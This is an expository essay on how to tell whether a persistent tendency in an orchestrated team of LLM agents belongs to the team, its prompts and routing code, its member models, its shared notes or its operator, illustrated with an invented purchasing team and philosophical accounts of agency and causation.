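# Tests for whether a goal belongs to an AI collective or to its orchestration layer

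## Orchestrated AI collectives and the places a goal can reside

An AI collective is a group of AI agents whose interaction produces joint behaviour. Each agent is usually a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, with tools that let it search the web, run code or place orders. Companies use such groups for research, programming and office work. In most of these groups, something separate from the individual agents assigns the work and passes on the results, which engineers call orchestration. It can take the form of written instructions or ordinary program code, and often includes another model that acts as manager.

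When an orchestrated AI collective pursues something steadily, people tend to say that "the system" has a goal, which leaves open where in the system the goal is. It may belong to the group, to the coordinating prompts and code, to one of the models, or to the company that set everything up. A company that wants to get rid of the behaviour has to know which part to change, and a customer who lost money because of it wants to know whom to hold to account. Tests that can help locate the goal include swapping the parts, modelling the whole group as a single agent, measuring how goal-directed its behaviour is, and checking whether it maintains itself and whether it resists reconfiguration.

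### The parts, and one task on its way through them

Each member of a collective is an agent, meaning a model together with its own context (the text it processes to produce its next output). The orchestration layer assigns and connects the members' work, and consists of the prompts, routing code, scheduling and any managing model. Shared notes, the stored messages and files that members later read, count as a separate part because the members write them while the system runs. The operator is the people or company that builds, configures and runs the system.

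In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a system whose parts are easy to see. One file lists each member's model, role prompt, tools, first tasks and the other members it can reach. An ordinary program reads the file, keeps a queue of tasks and messages for each member, and calls the member's model whenever something new arrives. Members cannot see one another's reasoning or chat history, and they communicate only through messages and files in a shared folder.

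Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the research feature of the company's assistant, Claude, handles a user's question. The question goes first to a lead agent, the managing model. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the plan might be lost. It then creates subagents, the members, and gives each one a written objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and a boundary to its task. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent either creates more subagents or ends the search and passes the findings to another agent, which matches claims to sources before the user gets the report.

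The lead agent makes many choices along this path, but within limits the operator set. Anthropic's prompts call for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and possibly more than ten subagents for complex research. The code makes the lead agent wait until a whole set of subagents has finished, so it cannot redirect one halfway. *Agents that Matter* (2026) prints the prompts of a similar lead agent, which restrict it further. It must create an exact number of subtasks, and when deciding whether to stop, it must reply STOP or CONTINUE. A tendency in the final output could have entered at any of these points.

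### Coordination with and without a manager

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths connect the models, from agents, in which a model directs its own process. A workflow might have one model write marketing copy and a second translate it, always in that order. When a model manages the others, the subtasks depend on the job, because the manager reads the request, decides what needs doing and writes the workers' instructions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) reports that some authors distinguish workflows from agents by whether the design fixes the number of model calls or a model determines it during the run.

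Groups can also work without a manager, with peers dividing a task among themselves through a shared message board, a vote or an auction. Such groups are uncommon in practice. Weber notes that central control dominated in 2025, based on published case studies from one software platform. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) similarly observes that even recent research prototypes built around a message board keep a control agent.

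*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removes the control agent and lets the members learn who should act. In the main experiment, three Minecraft agents, a Logger, a Miner and a Smith, have to produce an iron pickaxe. At every turn each agent submits a bid between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. Credit passes backwards through the game. An agent that won its turn with a bid *b* keeps the share 1 − *b* of the value that followed and passes the share *b* to whoever acted before it, so a higher bid makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it a smaller share of the credit. To teach bidding, the researchers restore the game to a contested turn, lower the winner's bid until the runner-up acts instead, continue the game, and train the agent towards the bid that led to the better result.

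After this training, the Logger's share of turns at step 120 of the game fell from about 80% to 45%, while the Miner's rose from about 10% to 40%. With the agents' trained playing skills held fixed, bidding earned a mean reward of 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best rival method of coordination. Nobody wrote this division of labour into a prompt, but the researchers did write the auction rule, the three roles and the reward, so a smaller orchestration layer remains.

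Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, would reserve the term "multi-agent system" for systems whose coordination emerges from interaction and could not have come from any central planner. He complains that most current products given that label are orchestrated applications, which seems a fair description of the market. For locating a goal, however, the difference is a matter of degree. The less the orchestration layer prescribes, the more of any steady tendency must come from the members or from their history with one another.

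### The purchasing team

In an imaginary example, a company sets up a purchasing team made up of a planner, three workers, a router and a file of shared notes, and instructs it to buy parts at the lowest price. The planner, a managing model, breaks each order into lots. The router, a few lines of ordinary code, sends each lot to a worker along with the list of suppliers. The worker compares the offers, places the order and adds a line to the notes, which the planner and the other workers read before the next order. Five suppliers, A to E, sell identical parts at identical prices, but the team keeps choosing A, although nobody asked it to.

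"Preference" here means only that orders go to A far more often than one time in five, and it implies nothing about feelings. The instruction contains no rule for ties. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call this kind of gap underspecification and think it is hard to avoid because foreseeing every case would cost too much. The company never decided between A and E, so the preference for A came from something else.

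Real models behave much like this. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable web services, wrote 100 requests for each group, and rotated the list so that every service stood first once per request. They then measured how far each model's choices lay from an even spread, using half the sum of the gaps between each service's share *P*ᵢ and the fair share 1/*K*:

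δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

With *K* = 5, the measure runs from 0, when a model spreads its choices evenly, to 0.8, when it picks the same service every time. Seven models averaged between about 0.25 and 0.37. The best predictor of a service being chosen was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. Extra training on text full of references to one service strengthened the preference for it, though no tested factor fully explained the pattern. Most of those models are old by now, but *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) found that all 12 models in a newer set favour some shops, hotel sites and publishers over others whose items meet the same requirements.

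So where might the purchasing team's preference be? There are at least seven candidates.

- The workers' model. All three workers may run on one model with a lean towards A left over from training.
- The planner, which might write "ask A for a quote first" into every subtask. Three neutral workers would then comply.
- The prompts. A sample order in the workers' instructions may happen to mention A.
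- The router, if it lists the suppliers alphabetically.
- The shared notes. The first order went to A by luck, a worker recorded that the parts arrived on time, and the next worker read the line.
- The team as a whole, if the preference comes from the way the parts work on one another and no part has it alone.
- The operator, who may have noticed the pattern and found it convenient.

*PriceBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that make bookings, found that some models chose whatever option was in a given place on the list, in both orders of presentation. The benchmark treats this as a failure that rules out measuring a preference at all. If a router sorts the options alphabetically and passes them to a model that always takes the first one, the team buys from A every time, even though neither the router nor the model favours A. If the router reverses the order, the team buys from E every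 time.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment that supports the idea that a preference can come from the group. The experiment repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had both agents in each pair pick a name from a list of ten letters. A match earned points and a mismatch lost them. No agent's prompt mentioned a larger population, and each agent remembered only its own last five rounds. The whole population still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for most of the models. Some letters won far more often than others, even for two models whose agents had shown no significant bias in their first choice, made without any memory. In another version that offered the full alphabet, the population always settled on "A" because single agents overwhelmingly picked "A" from the start.

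How much of the first result belongs to the group is debatable. When the list was cut to two letters, M and Q, agents with mirror-image memories did not make mirror-image choices. After one pair of failed rounds, an agent chose M 85% of the time; after the same rounds with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. So each agent had a bias that appeared only after certain histories, and the interaction produced those histories. It seems that the convention came from both the bias and the interaction, and that testing single agents without memory would have missed the bias.

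### Origin, control and ownership

"Where does the goal reside?" combines questions about the goal's origin (who or what set it), control (which parts of the system keep it in force now), and ownership (who or what it should rightfully be attributed to).

The purchasing team shows that a preference can originate in one place and be controlled from another. Suppose training made the workers' first model favor A. For a month the workers buy from A and fill the notes with remarks about A's reliable deliveries. The company then replaces the model with one that has no such preference, but the new workers read the notes and go on buying from A. The preference originated in a model that no longer runs. The notes now control it, and deleting them would end it. Its ownership is still unsettled. One could assign it to the team, on the ground that the team's own records sustain it, to the company, which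 could have stopped it at any time, or to nobody, on the ground that a leftover habit is not a goal.

Engineers can often change a system's preference without learning where it came from. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of the research system consistently chose content farms (sites that publish filler to rank high in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs, though nobody had asked for this. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped, which shows that prompts can override the preference, but not that a faulty prompt caused it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) similarly reports that models choosing among sellers weigh rating and price by default but readily shift to other criteria when the prompt names them.

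Existing law, at least in the United States, offers some answers about who is liable for what an AI agent does. Gabison and Xian treat the person or company that delegates a task as a principal, meaning someone on whose behalf another acts. A principal can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly, for supervising it carelessly, and, where it exercises enough control, for harm the agent does within its job. If the purchasing company's planner picks further agents for subtasks, the theory of careless supervision fits best. Gabison and Xian add that current models cannot consent to act for anyone, so the relationship is at most partly like the one between a human principal and agent. These rules don't determine whose goal the agent pursued, because a company can be liable for harm caused by a preference it neither had nor knew about.

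### Watching the team and changing it

A complete log of the team's orders would show the preference for A in detail but would not rule out any of the seven candidates, because an alphabetical list, a trained bias toward A and a flattering line about A in the notes can each produce the same log.

Song and colleagues faced this problem, and their approach is worth copying. They first compared items from different sources that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position on the page, and found strong preferences for some sources. Even when one item met one requirement fewer than its rival, models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time if it came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disfavoured source, compared with 2% when the sources were swapped. This comparison could not show that the label itself makes a difference, because items from a favoured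 site might differ in some other way that the matching had missed. Song and colleagues therefore tested the label directly by changing it. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and putting a favoured source's name on the same text raised its selection rate for every model in every field.

Philosophers call a change of this kind an intervention. Older theories explained causation in terms of what a free agent can bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Causation and Manipulability* explains why free action is a poor foundation for such a theory and why intervention is a better one. The philosopher James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the exact conditions. Let *X* be the part that is changed and *Y* the outcome. The change must fix the state of *X* by itself, overriding whatever normally sets it. It must affect *Y*, if at all, only through *X*. It must also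 not coincide with another cause of *Y* that works along a separate route. *X* is a cause of *Y* if some such intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability. An accident that meets these conditions also counts as an intervention, so no human action is required.

For the purchasing team, *X* might be the order of the supplier list and *Y* the share of orders that go to A. Shuffling the list at random while leaving everything else unchanged is an intervention. It doesn't count as one if the engineer who installs the shuffled list also empties the shared notes, because the change then affects the orders by a second path. It also doesn't count if she installs the list in the week when A runs out of stock, because the shortage affects the orders too. If a valid intervention leaves A's share unchanged, the list may still be a source of the preference for A, since the notes may be maintaining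 the same preference. This redundancy makes negative results harder to interpret than positive ones.

Clean interventions on collectives are difficult because the parts affect one another. Anthropic warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter what the subagents do. Woodward's conditions allow for this, since an effect that runs from the lead agent through the subagents to the outcome is part of the lead agent's effect. The problem is comparisons that change several things at once. Srinivasan and colleagues had the same model, working alone and in a team of one manager and eight coders, build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They set one target for catching cases and one for saving money, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage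 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's; with Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The arrangement clearly matters for some models, but it includes the number of agents, the division of the task and the manager's instructions, so the researchers had to vary single features afterwards to find out more. The only combination that reliably closed the gap was appointing one coder as safety lead and having the manager write a safety document.

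### Three accounts of having a goal

Interventions can show which parts affect the orders. Whether any part, or the whole, therefore has a goal depends on what it means to have one, and three accounts of this are in use.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, which treats a thing as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. If this predicts its behaviour well, and matching those predictions another way would take a great deal of work, then it has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. "The team wants to buy from A" predicts next week's orders well. So does "the workers take the first name on the list", which is simpler and also predicts the orders after someone re-sorts the list. The stance fits any system whose behaviour one can predict, so it may fit the team, the planner and a single worker at once.

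A functional account requires more internal structure: states that represent how things are, states that motivate, and a capacity to act on both. Christian List and Philip Pettit apply such an account to human groups such as companies and courts. In the purchasing team, different parts might fill these roles, with the notes representing A as reliable, the planner's instructions supplying the motive, and the workers placing the order. On that reading, no single member has the goal, though the team might.

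On the causal account, a system has a goal, roughly, if it acts as it does because of what its actions bring about, and would act differently if it learned that they brought about something else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from Kenton and colleagues (2023) and turns it into three conditions: the system acts toward an objective, has some model of what its actions lead to, and adapts when the relation between actions and outcomes changes. A thermostat does not qualify because its response to temperature is fixed. The paper calls the result "functional agency", a term easily confused with the functional account, and adds that it covers freedom in choosing the means to a goal that someone else may have set.

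The causal account suggests an experiment with the purchasing team. The company secretly changes the order forms so that an order to A brings parts from B and an order to B brings parts from A, but it lets the team see the delivery slips. A team with the goal of buying from A would start ordering from "B", while a team that merely takes the first name on the list would keep ordering from "A".

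## Whether the orchestration layer is part of the collective

Any test for where a goal resides needs a boundary around the collective. Suppose an engineer replaces the purchasing team's prompts and the preference for supplier A disappears. If the prompts lie outside the collective, the preference seems to have depended on the orchestration layer. If they lie inside it, the engineer has changed the collective itself, and the result is no evidence that the collective lacked the preference. Choosing between the collective and the orchestration layer would then be a false choice, because the layer is part of the collective.

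Philosophers have argued about the same boundary in companies for decades, and most of what they say carries over.

### The argument from firms

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes this structure as an organisational flow chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together these subordinate and combine individuals' intentions and actions into a decision of the corporation. Because of this structure, a manager's signature on a form can correctly be redescribed as the company buying parts.

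Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) likewise treats a group's organisation as central to its agency. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) adds a reason to think such groups are literally agents. If the best explanation of a thing's behaviour requires some property, we have provisional grounds for believing the thing has it. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. Economists can't explain firms without treating them as pursuing goals, so firms provisionally count as agents. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not, because no one needs a joint goal to explain what they do. List also suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware.

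None of these works argues about prompts and routing code, but they supply the materials for an argument:

1. A collection of individuals is an agent only if some structure turns their separate contributions into decisions of the whole.
2. The structure that does this is part of the agent.
3. In an orchestrated AI collective, the orchestration layer does it.
4. So if the collective is an agent, the orchestration layer is part of it.

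The first premise distinguishes the firm from the pedestrians. The third holds for most current products, though some coordination also happens through shared notes. The second is more doubtful, because a collective can depend on something that isn't part of it. A firm couldn't reach decisions without electricity or contract law, but neither is part of the firm.

A firm's charter, unlike contract law, shapes what that particular firm decides. A few lines of code can do the same. Suppose a purchasing team of three workers may buy from A only if A is cheap, reliable and quick. The first worker doubts the price, the second the reliability and the third the speed, and each accepts the other two points. If the code has them vote on each point separately, every point passes by two votes to one and the team buys from A, although every worker would have refused. If the code has them vote only on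 whether to buy, all three vote no. List and Pettit's formal work concerns cases of this kind, and List notes that in extreme cases no individual member shares the group's attitude. Here the team decides to buy only because of the voting rule, so it is hard to see what "the team's decision" could mean without that rule. The argument seems sound if its second premise is narrowed to structures that shape what the group decides.

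The philosopher Manuel Velasquez rejects this approach. As Fourie reports, he holds that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions while to some degree shaping them. He argues that only people have intentions in the literal sense, because only they have conscious minds, and that groups have intentions only "as if". Few people are confident that language models have conscious minds, so anyone applying this view to an AI collective would look past the member models and attribute any literal intention to the operator.

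### The layer as the operator's instrument

The case for excluding the orchestration layer from the collective begins with the operator's control over it. The operator writes the prompts, owns the code and can revise either without consulting any member of the collective. On this view, the orchestration layer is a set of controls and the members are machinery with no goals of their own, so any goal belongs to whoever works the controls. List accepts that some AI systems with limited capacities are best seen as advanced tools, but he thinks systems above some threshold of autonomy are agents distinct from their makers.

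An orchestration layer can be part of the collective even if someone outside the collective wrote or owns it. A firm's charter belongs to the firm, even though founders wrote it and shareholders own the firm. List distinguishes three roles through which people can become responsible for what a group does: enacting its actions as a manager or official, authorising them as an owner or director, and designing the organisation as a founder. He assigns parallel roles to the people around an AI system, but notes that people make up a firm, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and to be as it is. An engineer who writes a prompt and has no further involvement is therefore more like a founder than a manager. She is outside the collective, but her prompt may still be part of it. If she also approves every order, she has an enacting role, and it is harder to say whether she is outside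 the collective.

The remaining case for excluding the orchestration layer rests on a difference of degree. Amending a company's charter usually takes a formal procedure, while an operator can change a prompt between two orders. The more easily an outsider can rewrite a structure, the less that structure alone explains the group's behavior, and the more one has to know about the outsider.

### An owner, an army unit and a team that edits its prompts

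Suppose a firm has four employees and an owner who makes every decision and changes the rules whenever she likes. By the argument for inclusion, she is part of the firm, as its manager. But "the firm wants to expand" predicts nothing that "she wants to expand" does not, so List's argument gives no reason to believe in a second agent. Treating the employees as her instruments leads to the same result. An AI team in which the planner dictates each purchase and the workers comply resembles this firm. The planner is part of the collective, but the goal is still the planner's. Including the orchestration layer therefore changes the question from whether the goal lies inside or outside the collective to whether it belongs to a part or to the whole.

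An army unit is almost the reverse. Outsiders write its rules, appoint its officers, give it its mission and can dissolve it. If everything outsiders write and control were excluded from the unit, it would lose its ranks, drill and chain of command, leaving armed individuals who could not take a bridge. People count these things as part of the unit but leave out the headquarters that sends the mission. This suggests that the purchasing team includes the planner and router but not the employee who typed "buy at the lowest price". Once the typed sentence is in the planner's prompt, it is like a written order carried by a captain, which came from outside the unit but now guides it from inside.

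Who wrote a prompt is a poor test of whether the prompt is part of the team. Suppose the workers may rewrite their own prompts, and one of them changes "compare the offers" to "compare the offers carefully". By this test, the prompt would move from the operator's side to the team's, even though it does the same job as before. If the worker later restored the old wording, it is unclear whether the prompt would move back. Authorship has more bearing on whose the goal is, because a team that keeps an instruction it could delete is in a different position from a team that can't delete it.

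### An experiment on the router

The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed a criterion, called mutual manipulability, that researchers can apply by experiment. He developed it for neuroscience. In its original form, a thing's activity is a component of a system's behaviour if the thing is part of the system, some change to its activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes its activity. For example, a roundworm backs away when tapped on the head. If disabling a certain touch neuron prevents the retreat, and tapping the worm makes the neuron fire, the neuron's firing is a component of the retreat. Testing in both directions excludes background conditions. A power cut would stop the purchasing team, but making the team buy more parts has no noticeable effect on the power station.

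Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the second direction is impossible. Craver relies on Woodward's conditions for an intervention, under which a change to *X* may affect *Y* only through *X*. But a whole cannot behave differently unless some part of it does. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves when touched. The movement consists of certain cells releasing potassium and losing pressure, and their tissue collapsing. A touch causes the movement and the potassium release along separate routes, which Woodward's conditions forbid. And if parts and wholes do not cause one another, as nearly everyone in this debate assumes, the movement cannot cause the potassium release. So no valid intervention on the whole is possible, and on a strict reading of the criterion nothing has components.

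Woodward later relaxed his conditions to allow for dependencies of this sort. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the relaxed version permits the intervention but then classifies the movement and the potassium release as causes of each other. Their own remedy keeps Craver's criterion, requires a cause to come before its effect, and adds evidence from "fat-handed" interventions, which change several things at once. If interventions on the whole are fat-handed with respect to its parts, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also uses fat-handed interventions to explain links between levels without causation between them. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe a later version of the idea, on which the part-whole relation best explains why nobody can break the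 coupling. The evidence in these accounts is indirect because it rests on inference to the best explanation.

Craver's own reply is more useful to an engineer. Craver, Glennan and Povich say in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that experimenters never intervene on a whole. Tapping a worm, for example, starts a process, and the tap comes before the neuron fires. The experiments test whether the neuron's activity lies causally between the start and end of that process, which doesn't require a part to cause a whole. The revised criterion consists of three experiments and a condition that links them.

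In the purchasing team example, the process starts when an order for parts arrives and ends with a purchase from supplier A. The router lists suppliers alphabetically, and the workers take the first name. The activity being tested is the router's sorting.

1. The engineer submits orders while preventing the router from sorting, so that it sends the suppliers in random order. If sorting matters, A's share should fall to about one purchase in five.
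2. She makes the router send a worker a sorted list although no order has come in. A purchase from A should follow.
3. She submits an ordinary order and records what the router does. It should sort the list, and a purchase from A should follow.
4. She checks that the sorting she blocked and produced in the first two experiments is the same kind of activity that she observed in the third. If she had sent the worker a list with only A on it, the purchase would prove nothing, because the router never sends such a list in normal use.

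The sorting passes, so it is a component of the process by which the team favours A. If the workers' model instead preferred A wherever it stood on the list, shuffling the list would not change A's share, and the sorting would fail the first experiment. The router would still pass if the process were "an order arrives and somebody buys something" and the activity were forwarding the order, since there are no purchases without forwarding. Craver and colleagues insist that a mechanism is always for something a worm does, rather than for the worm itself. Experiments therefore can't settle whether the router is part of "the team" until someone names a behaviour.

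Prompts are harder to classify. Craver and colleagues discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. If you remove it, pedalling no longer moves the bicycle, but you can't drive the bicycle by working the bracket, and the bracket doesn't change when somebody pedals. Similarly, deleting a sample order that mentions A from a fixed prompt may end the preference for A, but the text stays the same whether or not an order arrives, so the third experiment detects no change. That result doesn't exclude the prompt from the collective, because Craver and colleagues offer their criterion as sufficient for being a component, not necessary. Where one direction succeeds and the other fails, Craver's original account leaves the matter undecided. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component because it takes part in an event between the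 pedalling and the motion, and a prompt that a model processes at every call has an equally good claim to be one.

The criterion also misses redundant parts. If one of a person's two kidneys is removed, the other takes over, so the experiment shows no loss even though both were working. The router's sorting could fail the first experiment in the same way if the shared notes also favoured A.

Something can meet the mutual manipulability criterion without belonging to the team. The criterion is also used in the debate over whether thinking extends beyond the skull, into notebooks for example, and Krickel (2020), in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, argues that it makes the extension trivial by admitting things that should not count. Supplier A's web form would be wrongly admitted in the same way. It lies between the order and the purchase, blocking it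 stops the purchase, and it becomes active whenever the team buys from A, but nobody would call it part of the team. Krickel adds the condition that genuine components be "behavior unspecific", which roughly means not tied to the one behaviour under study. This would exclude A's form and keep the router, which handles every order. It might also admit the payment service that the team uses for every purchase, so the condition helps but doesn't settle what belongs to the team. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of mechanisms often don't match those of things like bodies and cells. The router experiment can establish that the sorting helps to control the preference, but not where the team ends.

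### Whether there is one right boundary

Perhaps there is no particular place where the team ends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on four choices, which together make up a frame: the system's boundary, a set of causal variables that determines whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They argue that each condition in a common definition of agency depends on one of these choices. Without a principle about meaningful goals, for instance, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would have the goal of doing so, and a rock would have the goal of rolling downhill.

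In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wields a stick, which may count as an external object or as part of what acts and observes. Similarly, one can draw a boundary around a whole learning program, including its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of its network. Quantities such as the program's best possible policy can depend on which boundary is chosen.

In the earlier example, the router sorts suppliers alphabetically and the workers pick the first name. If the collective includes only the workers, it has no preference among suppliers and picks whichever is listed first. If it also includes the router, it buys from A whatever order the names arrive in. Both descriptions are correct, so two people who argue over whether "the team" prefers A may disagree only about where to draw the boundary.

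Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems to go too far. Bohr's example suggests that some plausible boundaries are better than others, since whether the stick should count as part of the person depends on what the person is doing with it. Craver and colleagues' rule that one must first name a behaviour also makes some boundaries better than others. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard. By that standard, a boundary that includes the router is better if the question is what the company will buy next week, and the narrower boundary is better if the company is about to move the same workers to another router. Some facts hold under any frame, such as that the orders go to E when the engineer reverses the list.

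Abel and colleagues start from a definition whose developers would object at an earlier point. As Fourie summarises their view, a genuine agent marks itself off from its surroundings, and a boundary that an observer supplies does not count. If an operator lists an AI team's members in a file, the team would fail this condition whether or not the list includes the orchestration layer. This is reason to doubt that the team is an agent in their sense, but a company that wants to know which part to change still needs a boundary.

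The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea challenge the search for goals inside the thing that pursues them. In their view, a larger surrounding structure generally directs a goal-directed thing. A bacterium swims towards food because it is in a chemical gradient that extends well beyond it, and when it strays, the gradient guides it back. These structures, or fields, can be nested. The workers in the purchasing team would be inside the orchestration layer's field, and the whole team would be inside the company's.

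If this is right, the case for excluding the orchestration layer is weaker, because bacteria are also directed from outside and so outside direction can't show that something is a mere instrument. But internal structure matters too. A bacterium with damaged receptors makes no progress in the same gradient, and in Srinivasan and colleagues' hospital experiment, the same team structure produced a large gap from the single agent when one model was used and almost none when another was. A surrounding structure can direct only things that can respond to it, and how they respond depends on what they are like. For AI collectives, externalism is probably best taken as advice to look at the layer around the members when they behave steadily, and at whoever maintains that layer when it is steady too.

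### Goals from outside

The company gave the purchasing team the goal of paying the lowest price. On the functional account, that goal is the team's own from the first order. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies List and Pettit's definition of an agent to a language model and counts the user's prompt and any fine-tuning as part of the model's motivational state. A goal that arrives in a prompt can motivate as well as any other. But then every program that follows instructions has its user's goals as its own, so the account sets a rather low standard for owning a goal.

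Dai calls this view of agency mechanistic and contrasts it with a volitional view, drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which agents make decisions based on their own desires. Dai argues that AI systems are not agents in the volitional sense and that people should judge them as outcomes of political processes, meaning contests between human wills. If Dai is right, the lowest-price goal can never become the team's own, no matter how long the team pursues it.

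List offers an analogy that falls between the two. Parents do much to shape their children, yet an adult child is a distinct agent, and the parents are not normally responsible for what the child does. By the same reasoning, a designer's part in causing an AI system's conduct does not by itself make the conduct the designer's. The analogy is a good answer to the view that a goal must remain with whoever supplied it. But it works because children grow up and become able to examine what their parents taught them and reject some of it, and a team whose operator rewrites the prompts every morning has had no chance to do the same.

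If the team kept seeking the lowest price after the company deleted the instruction, that would be one sign that the goal had become the team's own, though a leftover habit could persist in the same way. Stronger evidence would be the team extending the goal to cases the instruction never covered, such as by asking for bulk discounts or dropping a supplier that hides its delivery fees. Even then, the team may only be serving someone else's goal skillfully, just as soldiers can be inventive in carrying out a mission that still belongs to headquarters.

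The example of a firm suggests how a goal set by someone else can come to belong to a collective. Suppose a founder sets a firm's purpose, and thirty years later the board has kept it despite many chances to change it, sometimes to the firm's disadvantage. The purpose then belongs to the firm, even though it came from the founder. Among AI collectives, a team that is allowed to rewrite its own prompts comes closest to such a board, provided that it can change the goal as well as the wording around it, and that the operator doesn't then restore the old text.

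## Swapping prompts, routing code and member models

To find out what keeps the purchasing team buying from supplier A, the company can replace one part of the team, leave the rest unchanged and watch where the next orders go. If the orders spread over all five suppliers, the old part was helping to maintain the preference. If they still go to A, the team can maintain the preference without that part.

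### How to run a swap test

Before changing anything, the company chooses a measure of the goal, in this case A's share of orders, which would be 20% in a team with no preference. It then saves the team's whole state: the prompts, routing code, model versions, shared notes and unfinished orders. It starts two copies of the team from that state, one unchanged and one with a single part replaced, and gives both the same new orders. It repeats this many times for each part, then replaces parts in combination.

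Models don't give the same answer every time, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The company also has to treat each run, rather than each order, as one observation, because orders within a run influence each other. If the first order happens to go to A, a worker writes a line about it, and the next forty orders may go to A as a result.

Suppose the company makes 30 runs of 50 orders with each version, and A's share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. (These and all later figures for the purchasing team are invented.) The average of 30 runs has a standard error of 15/√30, or about 2.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.9 points. A fall from 90% to 85% could easily be chance, but a fall to 20% could not. The company should also stop and restart the unchanged copy, because a restart alone can disturb a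 team, for example by cutting off a half-finished order.

### Choosing a neutral replacement

A replacement is neutral if it does the old part's job without a bias towards or away from A. A neutral router is easy to build because it can pass the workers a shuffled list, which favours no supplier.

Prompts take more care to swap, because a new prompt must not restate the old goal. If the workers' prompt contains a sample order to A and the company asks a model to reword it, the new version may well keep that order. If the team then goes on buying from A, the company will conclude that the prompts don't matter, even though it only paraphrased the old one. A prompt that tells the workers to treat all suppliers equally could suppress a preference that comes from the models or the notes, much as Anthropic's advice on source quality overrode its research system's tendency to pick content farms.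 A neutral prompt describes the job and the price rule and names no supplier. If the goal under test is the lowest price, the prompt should leave out the price rule too.

Srinivasan and colleagues guarded against a related mistake in their hospital experiment. Some of their changes to the team added safety wording to its prompts, so an improvement might have come from the wording alone. They also ran a single agent whose prompt had two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, and compared the teams' results with the range between that agent's and an ordinary single agent's.

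A neutral model may be impossible to find, since all the models that Blankenstein and colleagues tested had favourites among interchangeable services. The company can instead try several models with different leanings. If the team switches to buying from D when it runs on a model that leans towards D, the preference depends on the model. If the team keeps buying from A whichever model it runs on, something else is causing the preference.

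Exchanging parts between existing agents also avoids the problem. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), four agents received another agent's memory and conversation history while keeping their own prompts, and two received another's prompts while keeping their own memory. The study measured messaging habits, not goals, but its design would suit two purchasing teams, one that favours A and one that favours D. If each team receives the other's notes and their preferences switch, the notes carry the preferences.

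As a last check, the company builds a team entirely from replacements, with empty notes. If A gets about 20% of the team's orders, the replacements are neutral enough. If A gets 60%, either a replacement favours A or something about the task does.

### A preference that grows back

Suppose the single swaps give these results:

| What the company changes | A's share of the first 10 orders | A's share of orders 41 to 50 |
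|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Prompts | 88% | 89% |
| Routing | 90% | 90% |
| Models | 85% | 86% |
| Notes (cleared) | 20% | 80% |

The notes keep the preference in force from one order to the next, since clearing them is the only change that ends it. But empty notes can't have brought it back, so some other part must be regenerating it. To find that part, the company clears the notes again and makes one further change each time:

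| What the company changes besides clearing the notes | A's share of the first 10 orders | A's share of orders 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| It stops the workers writing new notes | 20% | 20% |
| Prompts | 20% | 79% |
| Routing | 20% | 81% |
| Models | 20% | 20% |

The preference never returns while the notes are kept empty, so the team has no second store for it, such as a private memory in the planner. Among the other parts, only the models make a difference, with the old models bringing the preference back.

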